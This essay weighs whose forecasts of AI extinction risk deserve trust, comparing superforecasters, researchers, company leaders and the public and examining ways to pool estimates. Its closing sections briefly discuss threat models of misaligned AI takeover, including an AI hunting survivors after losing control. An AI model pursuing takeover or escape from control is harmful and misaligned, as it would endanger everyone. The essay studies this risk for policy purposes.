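All four predicted too much progress too soon, but this is a tiny sample that the site's editors chose for being outspoken. Grading by deadline also penalizes people who name early dates. If a breakthrough predicted for 2025 comes in 2026, the prediction counts as a miss, but a much less accurate prediction of 2040 would not appear on a list of bold predictions at all. This is how Todd could judge that company leaders had been closer to the truth about AI progress than LEAP's experts, even though many of the leaders' predictions failed.

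### What will 2030 settle?

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several are about AI's effects on the economy, including the share of people in rich countries who have or want a job, and the share of US output from software and information services. Others cover spending on computing research, global temperatures, pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons.

One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts are the better forecasters will rise by a factor of nine, enough to move someone from 50% to 90% confidence in them. If he doesn't, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a ratio of only 99 to 91, which would move the same person from 50% to 52% confidence in them, because the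 experts also thought he probably wouldn't.

The 2030 results will also let FRI compare forecasters' accuracy with their level of worry again, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. Those forecasts test long-range judgment better than the ones for 2024 or 2025, but 2030 is still seventy years before 2100.

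## Whose numbers deserve more weight?

No group deserves the most weight on the whole question. The XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions, so any reason to trust one group more has to come from the kind of knowledge the question needs. AI policy depends on some view of the danger, even if nobody states it, which is a reason for governments not to ignore all the estimates, as some critics think they should.

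### Superforecasters

Superforecasters have shown over many questions that events they call unlikely seldom happen, and most of them have no career or product that depends on AI. They also judge unfamiliar events by looking for similar ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters known. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, so a Greek exit looked unique, but a forecaster could still ask how often negotiations fail or how often countries withdraw from international agreements.

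The best objection to giving superforecasters more weight is that they earned their record on questions that had many precedents and were resolved soon. A literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether short-range skill carries over. Relying on precedent also tends to produce low estimates for anything new, whether or not it is going to happen. Someone who said every year that a virus had a tiny chance of closing most of the world's schools would have looked like an excellent forecaster until 2020.

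Narayanan and Kapoor say that if any of the estimates count, the superforecasters' should, because past research found that trained forecasters beat subject specialists. Critics reply that the best-known comparison treated the two groups' answers differently. It used a purpose-built algorithm to combine the forecasters' answers, but took the specialists' from a thinly traded prediction market. The XPT, which scored both groups on the same questions, found almost no difference in accuracy.

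### Machine learning researchers and safety researchers

Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, and thousands of them answered ESPAI, which did not select them for their views on risk. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that their guesses are informative even if they are poor forecasts. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to the earlier claim that none do, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax.

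But someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing how governments would handle a crisis, or whether people on a remote island would survive one. Most respondents had given the subject little thought, and they have no individual forecasting records. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treated respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. They also cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, a researcher's single percentage leaves out how unsure she is, which is valuable information.

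Safety researchers have spent far more time on the arguments, which is a reason to give their estimates more weight than those of people who have only good general judgment. However, people who already feared AI may have been more likely to choose this work. That alone doesn't disqualify them, since epidemiologists also tend to take epidemics seriously. But epidemiologists regularly find out where they were wrong when outbreaks occur, and nothing comparable corrects an estimate of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the safety community.

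Agreement among safety researchers is also weaker evidence than the number of researchers would suggest. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that two experts who have read the same articles are not independent sources. If the same few essays persuaded most of the 59 people at the 2026 summit, their median reflects the influence of those essays more than it reflects 59 separate judgments.

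### Company leaders and the public

Company leaders see new models before anyone outside does and know which safeguards failed in testing, so they might be among the first to know if danger were close. But O’Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing, and company leaders have a very large one. Their interests could lead them to overstate or understate the risk, so nobody knows which way to correct their figures. Their private information is more useful when they publish it, because outsiders can examine a test result but not the reasons behind a percentage given on stage.

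The public should have a say in how much risk of extinction from AI is acceptable, even though few of its members could defend a particular probability. Engineers can estimate how likely a dam is to burst, but the people living below it should have a say in whether the risk is worth the electricity. In the same way, people can judge that a 1% chance of extinction is too high without being able to estimate the chance themselves.

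People who see the same harms can also disagree about whether to accept the risk. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their researchers' answers with those from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as ways AI could harm people. Yet 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. The groups differed mainly on the benefits. Over a third of the public doubted that AI could improve people's lives at all, while fewer than 1% of the researchers did. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries, but it suggests that a panel of researchers would accept risks that the public would refuse.

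The public still has to get an estimate from someone. A person who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction but not a 1% risk can't decide whether AI is too risky until she has some idea which figure is closer to the truth.

### What Karger and Tetlock have said

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Luisa Rodriguez asked Ezra Karger which group to trust. He didn't pick a side, though he said he had strong views, which the XPT had barely changed. He thought the argument for superforecasters was their track record, and the argument for experts was that AI may be changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it.

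Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups. If people can't tell 1% from one in a million, both medians could be far too high. But the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the experts' median too low. Similarly, three of the superforecasters he invited refused because they thought the risks were too small to be interesting, so the superforecasters' median could be too high.

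Tetlock helped organise the XPT, but his papers with Karger are cautious about what such tournaments can do. In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that people could act on. After the results were in, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues said the methods could inform important debates, but acknowledged limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events. This is a much weaker claim than saying policymakers should adopt the 0.38% estimate.

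### The case for ignoring every number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts, though not to forecasting extinction as research. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden many people and companies, and the two think a government owes those affected a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability alone is not enough. If two professors announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

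A record of similar events could justify giving an estimate more weight. Car insurers have one, and switching to a different set of past accidents might change their estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep it under control. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help either, because there are too few for a reliable trend and they involve today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

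A good theory could take the place of a record. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how rare large ones are. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The closest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when it will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

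Forecasters might cite their past successes as a reason to trust their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a brilliant election forecaster wouldn't deserve belief if she predicted an alien landing, because the two subjects have too little in common. Scoring rules also barely penalize forecasters who greatly overstate tiny risks, so someone can do this and still have a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts without a record, a theory or a relevant score behind them are "feelings dressed up as numbers". The spread of answers supports their argument. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave less than about a hundredth of that. Averaging the answers doesn't remove biases that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its reasoning, but they want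 policymakers to ignore surveys that only combine researchers' guesses.

O'Donovan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They object to surveys that ask for probabilities, and they argue that a few powerful voices already dominate the debate. They want researchers and policymakers to work with the public on harms that already concern people. That may be a good idea, but it doesn't settle how much effort to put into preventing extinction. A government that works on misinformation still has to decide whether to fund research on controlling AI.

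Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate existential risk, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. As one reader pointed out under their essay, it is hard to see how they could know this. In a footnote, they place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, but someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everybody without permission would place it on the companies. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement about who needs whose consent.

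Another reader argued that forecasts of AI risk lack a clear baseline for judging the value of more safety work. An estimate of the danger from an asteroid can leave out any attempt to deflect it, which helps people judge whether deflection is worth paying for. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of extinction has assumed some amount of safety work, usually without saying how much, so her estimate doesn't show how far additional work would lower the risk.

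### Decisions imply an estimate anyway

Grace argues in the same AI Impacts document that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that does nothing about extinction from AI is acting as if the danger were negligible, or as if nothing could reduce it. Rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on the future, and she would rather rely on the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and she thinks they are often a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the exact figures.

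In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she works for Metaculus, also defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events in policy. Karger compares forecasts of existential risk with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, because both let people see where they disagree. The comparison is limited because economists can soon check inflation forecasts against actual inflation.

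These replies show that people who refuse to give a number are still making a bet, but not that using any group's number would improve it. Karger advises checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 0.3% instead of 3%, which are roughly the XPT's two medians for extinction from AI.

Suppose a government will pay up to $10 million to save a life and is considering two measures that would each cut the risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, either measure would prevent about 2.4 million expected deaths if the risk is 0.3%, and 24 million if it is 3%.

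| Cost of the measure | Cost per life if the risk is 0.3% | Cost per life if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $4,200 | About $420 |
| $50 trillion | About $21 million | About $2.1 million |

The cheap measure is worth buying whichever group is right, but the expensive one only if the experts are closer to the truth. This calculation assumes that officials know how much each measure would reduce the risk, which may be harder to estimate than the risk itself.

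*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In nearly every version of the model, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety. Whether to accept some risk of extinction in return for enormous wealth depends more on the assumptions, especially whether extra wealth keeps making people better off without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would help across a wide range of risks, so the two sides disagree less about cheap precautions than about halting development.

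### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that much of the trouble comes from asking for a single probability. He imagines a die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. You have firm evidence for a star on one face in six, which Lohn calls belief. The two blanks leave a star possible on four faces in six, which he calls plausibility. The difference between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance about the hidden faces.

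The same approach could change how the disagreement about AI looks. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the worried group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

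The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, so for the worried group it is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. On these figures, the groups would disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is. Nobody asked the groups about this, so it is only a possibility. The worried group had arguments it considered strong, so its belief was probably higher than the sceptics'.

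Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He admits that people would still be putting numbers on the unknowable, and that they have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. The extra questions would at least let policymakers distinguish a 5% based on careful study from a 5% that means "I have no idea".

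### What happens when we pool the answers

Someone who can't choose between the groups might combine them. Take the superforecasters' 0.38%, the machine learning researchers' 5% and the summit attendees' 25%. The mean is (0.38 + 5 + 25) / 3, or about 10.1%, and the median is 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the method that Samotsvety used, the three figures become odds of about 0.0038, 0.0526 and 0.333. Then:

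(0.0038 × 0.0526 × 0.333)^(1/3) ≈ 0.041

That converts back to a probability of about 3.9%. The mean is more than two and a half times the geometric result, although both methods give the three groups equal weight.

The methods differ because they respond to different answers:

| Method | Original figures | If the lowest were 0.0038% | If the highest were 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% | 10.0% | 26.8% |
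| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 0.9% | 7.8% |

Changing the lowest group's estimate from one in 260 to one in 26,000 barely affects the mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three quarters. That sensitivity is a drawback here, since people are worst at judging very small probabilities. But the geometric method has the advantage that if new evidence led all three groups to double their odds, the pooled odds would double as well, which isn't generally true of the ordinary mean. In a discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's author called the geometric mean of odds a sound default for such problems but accepted that there is a reasonable argument for simple means.

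The method used to average the estimates can matter more than the choice of whom to trust. Someone using an ordinary mean would have to give the superforecasters about 76% of the weight, and the other two groups 12% each, to bring the result down to 3.9%. A person who uses a different method and believes she is treating the groups equally could therefore reach the same figure as someone who trusts the superforecasters six times as much as either other group.

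All three methods treat the groups as interpreting much the same evidence differently. If the groups had independent evidence, the combined estimate could lie outside the range of their individual estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence reflects evidence against catastrophe, the combined estimate is 4.2%, because both experts' evidence favors safety. If the rest reflects only ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because neither expert has given any reason to doubt the other.

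The three inputs to these pooled figures describe different events, so none of the figures is an estimate of extinction risk. Similarly, averaging the chance of a flood this year with the chance of any storm this decade would not give the probability of any particular event.

### Different groups for different questions

It makes more sense to ask who knows most about each part of the problem. Forecasts about the pace of AI can be checked soon enough for forecasters to build a track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind. Here, the people who have predicted AI progress well before deserve the most weight, along with companies that publish internal results. The wording of forecasting questions still matters. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because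 the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought gave little indication of whether AI could replace workers.

How hard it would be to control AI is partly a technical question, so safety researchers' and machine learning researchers' views on that question should count for more, especially when others can repeat their experiments. Superforecasters may be better at judging whether companies would use a safe method that cost them money, or whether governments would react in time.

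Survival after a loss of control depends on things that few AI researchers study, such as how pathogens spread, how long food stocks last and how isolated communities cope. Specialists in pandemics and nuclear war know more about these, and generalists can check their reasoning. But an AI system, unlike a virus, might search for survivors. People who study what goals AI systems acquire are again better placed to judge whether it would.

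Splitting the problem also shows which expertise matters most to a particular reader. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI at about 25%. Someone who accepts both figures, and ignores misuse, gets:

P(extinction) = 0.80 × P(takeover, given general AI) × 0.25

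A reader who thinks that 20% of AI takeovers would end in human extinction would need to put the chance of takeover at 1.9% to match the superforecasters' 0.38%, and at 15% to match the XPT experts' 3%. Her choice between the two groups then depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, and a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of an ability to judge that. If she thought that only 5% of takeovers would end in extinction, a 7.6% chance of takeover would give 0.38%, and she would have more reason to consult people who study how populations survive disasters.
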